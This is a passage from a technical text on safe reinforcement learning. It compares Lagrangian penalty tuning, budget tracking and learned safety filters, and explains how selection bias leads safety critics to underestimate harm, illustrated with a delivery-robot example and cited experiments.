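Neural-network policies change gradually, and this delay causes larger swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains these swings with control theory. The update to the penalty weight λ adds up past errors, so λ keeps rising as long as harm is above the limit, even when harm is already falling fast. λ peaks when harm returns to the limit. By then the penalty is too strong, so the policy becomes overcautious, and λ falls until harm has risen back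 to the limit. The penalty is then too weak. λ therefore lags harm by a quarter of a cycle.

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines three responses to an error:

λ = max{0, K_P × (J_h − d) + K_I × I + K_D × D}

Here, I is the running sum of past errors, which never goes below 0, and D is the latest increase in harm, or 0 if harm fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each response. The K_P term reacts at once to a breach, and the K_D term reacts to rising harm before it reaches the limit. With K_P and K_D at 0, the controller behaves like the original method.

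In tests with simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards, the original method overshot or oscillated in most environments. Adding the K_P term damped the oscillations while rewards stayed high. A much larger K_I also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots received less reward. *Sauté RL*, by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), reports that in its tests PID control made training more stable, but the final policies performed about as well as those from the ordinary method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. Its update rule includes the PID and original rules as special cases, and its tests were in simulation.

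Faster control does not eliminate violations during learning. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have assumed that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

The right weight λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, λ has to rise tenfold to produce the same behaviour. Stooke and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the harm part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part. Learning then looked nearly the same when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

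Even with fixed units, the usable range of weights differs between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. As the weight increased, the agent kept more than 75% of the reward it earned without a penalty up to a weight of 1 in DarkRoom, 10 for a simulated car and a running robot, and 30 for two other simulated robots. By that standard, a weight of 10 would have been too high in DarkRoom but acceptable in the other four environments.

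### One weight for many decisions

A weight that keeps average harm within the limit can still allow too much harm in a particular decision, as it did when the robot took the shortcut.

Fixing λ at a higher value does not solve this, because decisions differ in how much reward is at stake. Suppose λ is 20, which keeps the robot on the main road for ordinary deliveries. An urgent delivery then adds 5 units to the reward for the shortcut. The shortcut now scores 15.1 and the main road 11.7, so the robot takes the shortcut even though the risk is still 30%. Preventing this would require a λ above about 38.

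Elsewhere on its route, the robot can cross a car park, which earns 1 unit more than going round but has a 4% chance of a collision at the next step. The designer accepts risks of up to 5%, so the robot should cross. The predicted harm of crossing is 0.036, so the robot crosses only if λ is below about 28. No single value of λ gives the intended result at both places, because λ sets how much extra reward justifies a given amount of predicted harm, whereas the designer wanted a limit on risk.

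A separate weight for each state could give both results. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that a single weight can leave a policy too cautious in safe places and still unsafe in hazardous ones. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning, described earlier, learns a weight λ(s) for each state, and their paper addresses the instability of training a neural network to output these weights. Such a network can also spread a high penalty from a hazard to safe places nearby, or lose a valid penalty for a state once the policy stops visiting it.

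Their method calculates a target for each weight and trains the network to predict it:

target = max{0, λ(s) + ρ × F(s)}

F(s) measures the future violation from s under the current policy, and ρ sets the strength of the correction. The method also adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which affects the policy immediately, while the weights are still adjusting. The weights are proven to converge under standard assumptions, and in experiments training was steadier than with earlier methods. The robot would still have to learn a high weight for urgent deliveries from experience, including the collisions that show it is needed.

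### Adding disagreement and the proposer's preference

A score can include terms other than reward and harm. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use one to choose between actions proposed by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands. They leave the model itself unchanged. Before deployment, they run a tree search in a simulator. The search tries many of the model's proposals, lets the model continue from each one and records the discounted reward. They then train a small evaluator with five outputs, or heads, to predict these results without the simulator. On the robot, each candidate receives the score

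score = μ − λ₁ × σ + λ₂ × log p

Here μ is the average of the five predictions and σ is their standard deviation, which is large when the heads disagree. The last term reflects the original model's preference, because p estimates how likely the model is to propose that candidate. The weight λ₁ was 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the benchmark, and λ₂ ranged from 0 to 0.1.

One instruction was to find a plate and take it to a brown table, but it also mentioned an apple on the sofa. The model assigned a p of 0.4375 to a plan that went to the sofa and only 0.0625 to a plan to fetch the plate, but their predicted values were −0.128 and 0.295. If we ignore disagreement, a λ₂ of 0.1 gives scores of about −0.21 for the sofa plan and 0.02 for the plate plan, so the robot fetches the plate. If λ₂ were above about 0.22, the difference in p would outweigh the difference in value and the robot would go to the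 sofa.

On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, this method raised the average success rate from 42.8% to 55.6%, with 250 trials for each version. In a simulated navigation benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 39.2% of the time alone, 43.3% when it chose its most common proposal, and 56.1% with the full method, so much of the gain there came from the learned values and not just from having more candidates.

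None of the terms measures harm separately. The values predict task reward, so a collision that does not stop the robot from finishing may not lower the score. The disagreement term penalises uncertainty about reward, not harm. It can also miss errors, since all five heads learn from the same targets and may be wrong in the same way. A designer could also subtract a predicted-harm term, λ × Q_h, but disagreement about harm would then need to raise the prediction, as in upper-bound cost estimates.

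### When enough reward buys harm

The main objection to an additive score is that enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm, which Bista also raises against treating harm as negative reward. In the urgent delivery, only 5 extra units of reward were enough to outweigh a 30% risk. Overestimating the shortcut's reward value by 5 would have the same effect.

This objection still holds when the trade-off is explicit. With λ at 20, the designer can see that a collision that is certain to happen subtracts 20 units from the score, but may never have meant any amount of reward to justify a collision. A larger λ only raises the reward needed to outweigh a collision, and when λ is above 229 the robot stops making ordinary deliveries.

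Multiplying reward by the probability of staying safe is a partial answer. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, train a policy on rewards that they have reduced in this way. Their safety critic outputs the probability of staying safe, which is 1 − Q_h when Q_h is an undiscounted probability of violation. Each reward becomes

r × (1 − Q_h)ᵏ

The power k controls how cautious the agent is. An action that is certain to cause a violation scores zero, however large its reward. With k at 1, applying the same factor to the delivery robot's full reward values gives 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 for the shortcut, 12 × 0.98 = 11.8 for the main road and 9 for waiting. The robot therefore takes the main road, but it would wait if k were above about 14.

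A large reward can still outweigh a harm that is only probable. In one of Mhamed and Gu's examples, a risky action is worth 200 but leads to a violation half the time, and a safe action is worth 20. With k at 1, the risky action still scores higher, at 100 to 20. With k at 4, its score falls to 12.5, below that of the safe action. Raising k without limit would leave only perfectly safe actions with any value. In a task where even the safest action is safe only 70% of the time, every action would then be worth 0 and the agent would have no basis for choosing.

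The method also requires rewards that are never negative. Multiplying a reward of −10 by 0.98 gives −9.8, while multiplying it by 0.7 gives −7, so the more dangerous action would score higher. Mhamed and Gu add a constant to every reward to prevent this, but the constant changes the trade-off between reward and predicted harm. If the delivery robot received 20 extra units at every step, all its reward values would rise by 200. With k at 1, waiting would then score higher than the main road, 209 to 207.8. With an additive score, the same constant would not change the ranking.

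Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, use a multiplier that can become negative. It depends on T, the cost so far in the run plus the predicted future cost:

weight = bᵈ / (bᵈ − 1) × [1 − b^(T − d)]

With b at 3 and the limit d at 25, the weight is almost 1 for most totals below the limit. It falls to 0.67 at a total of 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. Past the limit the weight is negative, so a larger positive reward lowers an action's score and cannot make up for a predicted breach. But T uses an average prediction. If a run has accumulated 10 units of harm and an action has a 10% chance of adding 100 more, the expected total is only 20 and the weight is still about 0.996.

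### Tracking the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues answer the objection by making the remaining safety budget part of the state. The agent starts with a budget z equal to the limit d. After each step with cost c, the budget becomes

z′ = (z − c) / γ

where γ is the discount factor for cost. In terms of reward, the agent earns r as usual while z is at least 0. Once z is negative, it receives −n at every step, where n is a very large number.

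In the example of the agent with a budget of 100 and two possible orders for 60 each, suppose each order earns 50 units of reward and λ is 0.5 per unit of money. Each order scores 50 − 30 = 20, so the agent places both. A λ above 0.83 would block both orders, because the score treats them identically. An agent that tracks its remaining budget z has 40 left after the first order. Placing the second would take z to −20 and trigger the penalty, so the agent can learn to accept the first and refuse the second.

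That calculation uses a γ of 1. At 0.9, the budget grows whenever the agent spends nothing. The remaining 40 becomes 44.4 after the first update and passes 60 three idle steps later, so the agent could place the second order and spend 120 in total. A budget in real money needs a γ of 1, which Sootla and colleagues used for their method in all their experiments.

Because z is part of the state, the Bellman equation still holds and ordinary learning algorithms work without a penalty weight. Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and some policy can avoid the penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. They also prove that as n grows, the optimal values approach those for infinite n.

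The researchers tested the method on a simulated double pendulum, where doing the task better incurred more cost. Two methods that limited average cost met their limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so individual runs varied widely. The version with a budget stayed much closer to the limit on each run. When they removed z from the state but kept the penalty, the agent became overcautious and left much of its budget unused. In more complex navigation tasks, a few runs still exceeded the budget.

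Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but the number was higher again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, because ordinary costs in the task were between 0 and 1. Their method also does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adjusts the starting budget during training to reduce these violations. InferenceGuard applies budget tracking to language models.

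A budget can also be combined with a capped penalty. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) track how far the agent has exceeded its budget. The penalty for further harm is 0 while the agent is within budget, rises as the excess grows, and then stays at a maximum. The reward function stays fixed, whereas a changing λ keeps altering the rewards that the value estimates have to predict. They prove that the total violation after T steps grows roughly with √T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards 0. The method aims to meet a limit on long-run average harm, and because the penalty is capped, a large enough reward can again outweigh the penalty for harm.

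Sootla and colleagues' answer to the objection works best for harms that build up in predictable amounts, such as spending or wear. For the delivery robot, any collision would exceed a budget of 0, so with an infinite n it could only wait, as it would under a worst-point limit of 0. A finite n would again put a fixed penalty on a collision. After a collision, the robot would receive −n instead of 1 at every step, a discounted loss of 10 × (n + 1). An n of 200, the value in the pendulum experiments, would therefore act like a λ of 2,010. That is far above 229, so the robot would still wait and never take the main road, even though the road's 2% risk is within the designer's 5% limit.

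## Using predicted harm to rule actions out

A safety filter deals with harm before reward. It removes every candidate action whose predicted harm exceeds the limit d, and the agent takes the best of the rest:

choose a to maximise Q_r(s, a), among the actions with Q_h(s, a) ≤ d

The delivery robot's options, including the side street, look like this with d at 0.05:

| Candidate action | Reward value | Predicted harm | Passes the filter |
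|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 14 | 0.197 | No |
| Side street | 12.3 | 0.045 | Yes |
| Main road | 12 | 0.013 | Yes |
| Wait | 9 | 0 | Yes |

The robot takes the side street, which no penalty weight could make it do. It still does so when an urgent delivery adds 5 units to the shortcut's reward, because it rules out the shortcut before comparing rewards. It also crosses the car park, where the predicted harm of 0.036 is within the limit, so a single limit gives the designer's intended result in both places.

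A limit on each decision does not necessarily limit the risk of a whole trip. Suppose the route passes ten car parks, each with a 4% chance of a collision if the robot crosses and none if it goes round, and that harm is undiscounted. If Q_h is best-achievable harm, it is calculated as if the robot will go round all the later car parks. Each crossing then has a predicted harm of 0.04 and passes the filter, so a robot that crosses all ten has about a 34% chance of a collision over the trip. If Q_h instead predicts harm from what the filtered robot will actually do, crossing the ninth car park has a predicted harm of 0.078, because the robot will go on to cross the tenth. The filter blocks that crossing and all the earlier ones, so the risk for the trip stays at 4%. A limit of exactly 0 avoids the problem, because risks of 0 add up to 0.

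### Resampling and recovery in 2020

Srinivasan and colleagues built an early learned filter, Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL). It sets the policy's probability of taking any blocked action to 0 and scales up the other probabilities to sum to 1. If the delivery robot's policy gave the blocked shortcut a probability of 0.5, the side street and the main road 0.2 each and waiting 0.1, the filtered probabilities would be 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

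An agent that controls motors has a continuous range of actions and can't list them all. SQRL therefore samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose predicted harm is above the limit, and picks one of the others, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted harm. Among later methods, Conservative Safety Critics resamples actions using a deliberately pessimistic critic, and value-filtered decoding applies a similar rule to text from language models.

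The agent first trains where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and then learns a harder task with the filter in place. In the first stage it looks for actions just below the limit, because it learns most from these about where the boundary lies. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, about a third as often as a robot without the filter. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped it least often but did the task less well than the unfiltered version.

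Lowering the limit also made the agent more cautious, as a designer would hope. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent crossed the bridge when the limit was 0.2 and took the long way round when it was 0.05.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policies stay within the limit, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover everything the agent encounters later, and every safe state must offer a safe action. Also, any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above the limit. The car park breaks this last assumption because its 4% risk is below the 5% limit.

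Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in the same year, switches to a second policy rather than resampling. A task policy learns from reward alone. When it proposes an action whose predicted harm exceeds the limit, a recovery policy trained to minimise predicted harm acts instead. Both the critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, which the researchers collected by, for example, steering the agent into the nearest obstacle.

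Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of task successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on a surgical robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it. If a filter intervenes at the last moment, the fallback policy may have neither the skill nor the time to escape. The researchers suggest that the critic's warning could also be used to call a human supervisor.

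### Changing an action as little as possible

Replacing a blocked action with the safest one can be a large overreaction. Suppose the delivery robot is 1.5 metres from a parked van and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second. It can stop in time from any speed up to about 1.7 metres per second. If its policy proposes 2, the safest replacement is to stop, but slowing to 1.7 would be enough. A minimal-intervention filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

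minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖², subject to Q_h(s, a) ≤ d

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a compromise for a robot hand that must turn an object without dropping it. The filter searches along the line between the proposed action and the fallback action. On a scale where negative harm is room to spare, an action passes if

Q_h(s, a) ≤ β × Q_h(s, a_fallback)

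where β is at least 0 and less than 1. If the fallback action has a predicted harm of −1, a β of 0 allows any action up to 0, and a β of 0.8 requires −0.8 or lower. A larger β therefore makes the filter brake earlier and more smoothly.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, kept the simpler rule of substituting the safest action. They tested it on a simulated car whose shortest path to the goal ran through a forbidden zone. Without a filter, the car had an average return of 46.4 but stayed safe in only 1.7% of episodes. With the filter, it stayed safe in every episode and its return was 7.1, the highest among the methods that were always safe. The same filter also kept a car with random controls safe in every episode, because it evaluates actions without regard to the policy that produced them.

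This independence can also cause trouble. Sue and colleagues warn that a task policy and a filter may deadlock if their aims conflict strongly. If the delivery robot's policy does not account for the filter, the robot may drive up to the lane, propose to enter, get stopped and propose to enter again. Making the smallest correction at each step keeps the robot as close as possible to a plan it cannot carry out, when it needs another route.

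### Reward values that ignore the filter

A problem similar to the deadlock occurs in the reward estimates. Standard Q-learning trains Q_r on the best action in the next state, whether or not the filter will allow it. Suppose the robot has to choose between two squares, each worth 1 unit on arrival. The best exit from the north square is a lane worth 14, but the filter will block it, and the best permitted exit is worth 12. The best exit from the south square is worth 13, and the filter allows it.

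| Choice | Q_r if every exit counts | Q_r if only permitted exits count |
|---|---|---|
| North square | 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 | 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 |
| South square | 1 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.7 | 1 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.7 |

The robot goes north for a reward it will never collect. The filter keeps the robot safe, but the robot earns less than it could have. Such errors can grow large. If blocked actions made every later step appear to earn 2 units more than the robot could actually earn, the total overstatement with a discount factor of 0.9 would be 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.

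The cure is to apply the filter inside the training target as well:

y = r + γ × max Q_r(s′, a′), over the actions a′ with Q_h(s′, a′) ≤ d

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a Bellman equation of this restricted kind in the theoretical analysis of *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*. Its operator is still a contraction as long as the permitted set stays fixed and contains at least one action. When the set is empty, the target should use the value of the fallback action, because the agent will take that action.

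An agent can get the same effect without changing the equation if it treats the filter as part of its environment. Recovery RL used an early version of this approach. When the task policy proposes to enter the lane and the recovery policy stops the robot, the training data pair the proposal to enter with the outcome of stopping, so the task policy learns that proposing to enter the lane leads to no progress. When Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed its task.

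Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that training through a filter need not reduce reward in the long run. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which allows any action that keeps the agent in the feasible set and replaces any other action with one that does. A policy that never risks a violation proposes only actions the filter allows, so its return is the same with or without the filter. Because the filter also makes every other policy safe, the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy.

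The theorem applies when no violation may ever occur. That requirement can itself reduce long-term value, but the theorem shows that the filter doesn't reduce it further.

The agent must also keep the same filter after training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Turning Safety into Competence* for two four-legged robots that try to cross each other's goal line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force such failures, then trained the playing policies with the filter in place. In simulation, these policies had higher win rates than eight other safe-learning methods. They also prove that, once both players reach equilibrium, neither can improve its result by switching to another safe strategy, provided the filters are perfect and the opponent also plays safely.

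### Filtering with incomplete observations

Liu and colleagues designed their method for agents that cannot observe the whole state. One of their test cases is an insulin controller that reads a glucose sensor every three minutes but does not observe meals, and insulin acts with a delay. The textbook approach is to plan using a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state. This requires a lot of computation and a good model of the patient.

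Liu and colleagues instead summarise the recent past. Their default window covers eight readings, or 24 minutes. For insulin control, the summary includes the current glucose level, its trend, the last dose and an estimate of the insulin still active. A network uses this summary to predict the risk of a violation in the near future for each possible dose. The controller discards doses with a predicted risk above 0.25. If no dose passes, it gives the one with the lowest predicted risk.

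The choice among the remaining doses also depends on risk. The controller has five reward critics and mixes their highest and lowest estimates, Q⁺ and Q⁻:

Q_gate = (1 − risk) × Q⁺ + risk × Q⁻

If the critics' estimates range from 4 to 10, a dose with a risk of 0.05 scores 9.7 and one with a risk of 0.20 scores 8.8. When the critics agree, Q⁺ and Q⁻ are equal, so the risk doesn't affect the score. The training reward includes a separate penalty for predicted risk.

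A short history can replace the full one only if older events soon stop mattering. Under that assumption, the error in the reward values shrinks exponentially as the window grows. But the error bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99, so an agent that gives distant rewards more weight needs a summary that leaves out very little.

In simulated adults, the controller kept glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a planner that used beliefs, and took about a ninth of the computing time. However, glucose was too low 4.2% of the time, about twice as often as with three of the other learned controllers. Fixed rules also withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling, so the learned filter was not solely responsible for safety. In a navigation test, the method incurred two thirds less in safety penalties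 than an unconstrained agent but earned roughly half the reward.

The risk estimate looks only a short way ahead, so it can still miss delayed harm.

### When no action passes

A filter that only rejects actions leaves nothing to choose from when every action is above the limit. For the car travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 15 metres ahead, the worst point is +5 with full braking and +25 with half-strength braking. With a limit of 0, the filter rejects both, even though the car has to do something and full braking is plainly better.

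When every action exceeds the harm limit, SQRL and the insulin controller both take the action with the least predicted harm. This works only if the measure of harm still distinguishes between the actions. For example, if a violation is certain whether a car brakes fully or at half strength, both actions have a violation probability of 1, and the rule could pick either. It would pick full braking if harm were measured at its worst point. A designer who uses a probability for the limit may therefore want a second, graded measure for emergencies.

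Handing over to a fallback policy has a similar weakness, because the fallback can itself be dangerous in some situations. For example, "stop and wait" is sensible on the pavement but dangerous in the middle of a crossing.

The minimal-intervention filter has the most trouble when no action is permitted, because it has no closest permitted action to choose. Engineers can add a separate emergency controller, but then they need a rule for when to switch to it. FAITH, a method for humanoid robots by Zhang and colleagues, avoids the switch by making the filter itself shift towards the least harmful action.

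### FAITH: a learned filter for a humanoid

FAITH trains four networks. The first, the safety critic, estimates the best-achievable worst point. Computing its training target requires the least harmful next action, but a robot with 29 joints has far too many possible actions to search. A second network, the backup actor, therefore learns to output actions with low predicted harm, and the critic uses its output as the next action in the discounted worst-point equation.

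The third network is the filter. It takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction, which the robot adds to the proposal. Training minimises

‖a_executed − a_proposed‖² + λ × max{0, Q_h(s, a_executed) + δ}

δ is a safety margin, and λ weights predicted harm against the size of the correction, not against reward. If the proposed action already passes by at least this margin, both terms are 0 when the filter leaves it unchanged. If it does not pass, the second term pushes the action towards the permitted set and the first keeps the change small. The filter makes almost no corrections at first, and λ rises during training.

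When nothing passes, the second term is positive for every action, so a large λ makes the filter favour low harm over a small correction. Let a_λ be the action that minimises the loss and a_Q the least harmful action available. Since a_λ has the lowest loss, its loss is no higher than that of a_Q:

‖a_λ − a_proposed‖² + λ × Q_h(s, a_λ) ≤ ‖a_Q − a_proposed‖² + λ × Q_h(s, a_Q)

The distance between two actions cannot exceed diam(A), the largest distance between any two points in the set of actions A. Dropping the first term and rearranging gives

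Q_h(s, a_λ) − Q_h(s, a_Q) ≤ diam(A)² / λ

With a single motor command between −1 and 1, diam(A)² is 4, so a λ of 100 limits the excess harm to 0.04. With 29 such commands, diam(A)² is 116, and the same guarantee requires a λ of 2,900. The bound assumes that the filter finds the best correction for every input, which a trained network does only roughly. It also limits only predicted harm, so it doesn't protect against errors in the critic's predictions.

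The fourth network, the task policy, learns from the ordinary task reward while its actions pass through the filter. The other networks learn from a large store of past experience so that they don't forget dangerous situations once the task policy stops encountering them. On some runs, the backup actor takes control to produce more varied data, but the task policy isn't trained on that data. After training, the robot runs only the task policy and the filter.

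Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to keep every part of its body out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. The robot walked at a commanded speed in both tasks, and in one it also received a push at the start. They compared FAITH with a barrier filter, which uses a simplified model of the robot and limits how fast the robot may approach a protected area. Raising the filter's gain allows a faster approach. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs.

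| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Push: safe runs | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return with about 2 unsafe runs in 4,096. The barrier filter was as safe only at settings that kept 90% of the return or less. With a gain of 1, it kept almost the same return as FAITH but had about 12 unsafe runs, so FAITH has a small advantage.

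The results on the push task are less clear. FAITH was safer than the strictest barrier filter by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, and its return was about 30% lower. Much of that loss was by design. The task counts only intrusion into the protected area as harm, so the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. In the runs where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion with FAITH was on average about 40% smaller than with no filter and 7% smaller than with the best barrier filter.

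Simpler tasks show the effect of training the task policy with the filter. In one, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although its reward is highest 2 units away. FAITH stayed safe from every starting point where that was possible, and its return of −220.6 was close to the best achievable, −219.4. When the task policy trained without the filter, the return fell to −230.5 and some runs became unsafe. On a driving task, training without the filter reduced the return from 19.2 to 9.0.

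The maximum λ mattered even more. With the maximum set to half its normal value, the point stayed safe in 99.99% of runs, but at a quarter, almost every run ended in a violation. FAITH's filter is itself a weighted sum, so the task policy can override it if the weight is too low.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim a formal certificate for the result, because Oh and colleagues' theorem covers a perfect filter, whereas FAITH's filter has a finite λ and learns from a discounted, imperfect critic. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person, but did not collect safety statistics in that demonstration.

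### Filters compared with a single score

A filter's main advantage over an additive score is that high predicted reward cannot make up for predicted harm above the limit. Even an error in Q_r cannot bring back an action that the filter has removed. The limit is also easier to set than the weight on harm in an additive score, because a designer can discuss a 5% risk of collision without first deciding how many deliveries would offset a collision.

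The drawback is that predicted harm below the limit does not affect the choice. The delivery robot takes the side street instead of the main road to gain 0.3 units of reward, even though the predicted harm is more than three times as high. A designer who wants to avoid this can combine the two methods by removing actions above the limit, then subtracting λ × Q_h from the scores of the rest. With λ at 20, the main road scores 11.7 and the side street 11.4, so the robot takes the main road. The shortcut is above the limit, so it stays ruled out even when a delivery is urgent.

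Small errors near the limit are a more serious problem. If an action has a true risk of 0.06 and the critic estimates 0.049, the filter passes it as fully acceptable. In an additive score with λ = 20, the same error would change the result by only 0.22 units.

The insulin controller shows how often this can happen even with a very accurate predictor. Liu and colleagues compared each predicted risk with the risk they later calculated from the actual next glucose reading. The average error was only 0.0055, and the two risks fell on the same side of the limit in 98.12% of steps. At one decision every three minutes, the remaining 1.88% amounts to about nine wrong decisions a day. Nearly all of these errors were in the dangerous direction. The predicted risk was above the limit in 47.60% of steps and the calculated risk in 49.27%, so about 1.8% of steps passed when they should have failed, and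 only 0.1% did the reverse.

A margin below the limit catches some of these errors but also rules out good actions. Lowering the delivery robot's limit from 0.05 to 0.04 would exclude the side street. Sue and colleagues needed a very large margin when they moved their filter to a soft robotic limb, because the simulator they had trained it on was off by about 15 degrees and the task's limit was 30 degrees. The filter kept the limb inside the limit but became very conservative.

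Where a simulator is accurate, the agent can check a proposal directly instead of relying on the critic. Oh and colleagues tried this with a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. Before each action, the filter simulated the proposal followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the proposal only if the car came safely to a stop. The car had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that used only the learned value allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter. The direct check works only if engineers know at least one state in which the agent can remain safely, which for this car was standing still.

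## Why choosing the best-looking action favours underestimated harm

A safety critic can be right on average about every action and still underestimate the harm of the action the agent takes. It overestimates harm for some candidates and underestimates it for others, and an agent that looks for low predicted harm tends to pick the underestimated ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same selection bias in business decisions. A manager who always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased.

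### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose each candidate's estimate is its true harm plus noise that averages zero. Call the candidate with the lowest estimate "pick" and the truly safest candidate "best". The estimate for pick is never above the estimate for best, and the estimate for best is correct on average. Therefore

E[estimate for pick] ≤ true harm of best ≤ E[true harm of pick]

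On average, the lowest estimate is at or below the safest candidate's harm, while the harm the agent actually risks is at or above the safest candidate's harm. Ben-Haim (2019) proves this in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* for values that the agent maximises, and reversing the signs gives the version for harm. Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that if one candidate is safer than all the others, the lowest estimate is unbiased only when that candidate has the lowest estimate every time.

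Suppose the delivery robot's planner proposes ten paths past a group of pedestrians. Each path has a true harm of 0.06 and the limit is 0.05, so the safety filter should reject them all. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. A single path passes whenever its error is −0.01 or lower, which happens 31% of the time. The chance that the filter rejects all ten is 0.69^10, or 2.5%, so at least one passes 97.5% of the time.

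| Number of candidates | Average lowest estimate (true harm 0.06) | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.043 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.037 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.029 | 97.5% |

A planner that proposes more options therefore makes this filter less safe. A safe alternative does not necessarily help. If one of the ten paths had a harm of 0 but earned less reward than the other nine, at least one of those nine would still pass the filter 96% of the time, and the robot would take it for the extra reward.

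The limit also favours underestimated harm, even when there is only one path to consider. The estimate for a path with a true harm of 0.06 is unbiased overall, but it averages 0.037 when the path passes. More dangerous actions are underestimated by more when they pass, because they need a larger error to do so. A path with a true harm of 0.07 passes only 16% of the time, but its estimate is then too low by 0.031 on average.

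The designer could reduce the chance that any of the ten paths passes to 5% by lowering the limit from 0.05 to about 0.009, but a path with a true harm of 0.02, which is within the original limit, would then pass only about 29% of the time. Reducing the noise to a quarter would take about sixteen times as much data and still leave a 21% chance that at least one of the ten passes under the original limit.

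The bias is largest when the candidates are equally harmful. If three paths have true harms of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the safest has the lowest estimate 73% of the time, and the lowest estimate is on average 0.011 below the true harm of its path. The 0.011 figure uses a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader found an error in their simulation. Their original numbers would have put the bias at only 0.004, so as the gaps between true harms grow, the bias shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested.

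Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, expected large biases in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and smaller ones in games, where few moves are good. The delivery robot's original choice of routes is more like a game. The shortcut's predicted harm of 0.197 is more than seven standard deviations above the limit, so noise of this size would almost never make it appear to meet the limit. A robot that samples hundreds of similar motor commands near the limit is far more likely to choose one whose harm it has underestimated.

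### When candidates share their errors

Similar actions usually have similar errors, because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Smith and Winkler show the effect with two equal options whose estimates are each either high or low by a fixed amount. If the estimates are of harm and their errors are independent, at least one estimate is low 75% of the time, so the lower of the two is too low on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are low half the time and high half the time, and the bias disappears. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is low every time.

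To work out cases in between, treat each error as the sum of a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use this model for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. Comparing candidates exploits only the part of the error that differs between them. For the robot's ten paths, with the total noise still at 0.02, the results are:

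| Correlation between errors | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 49% |
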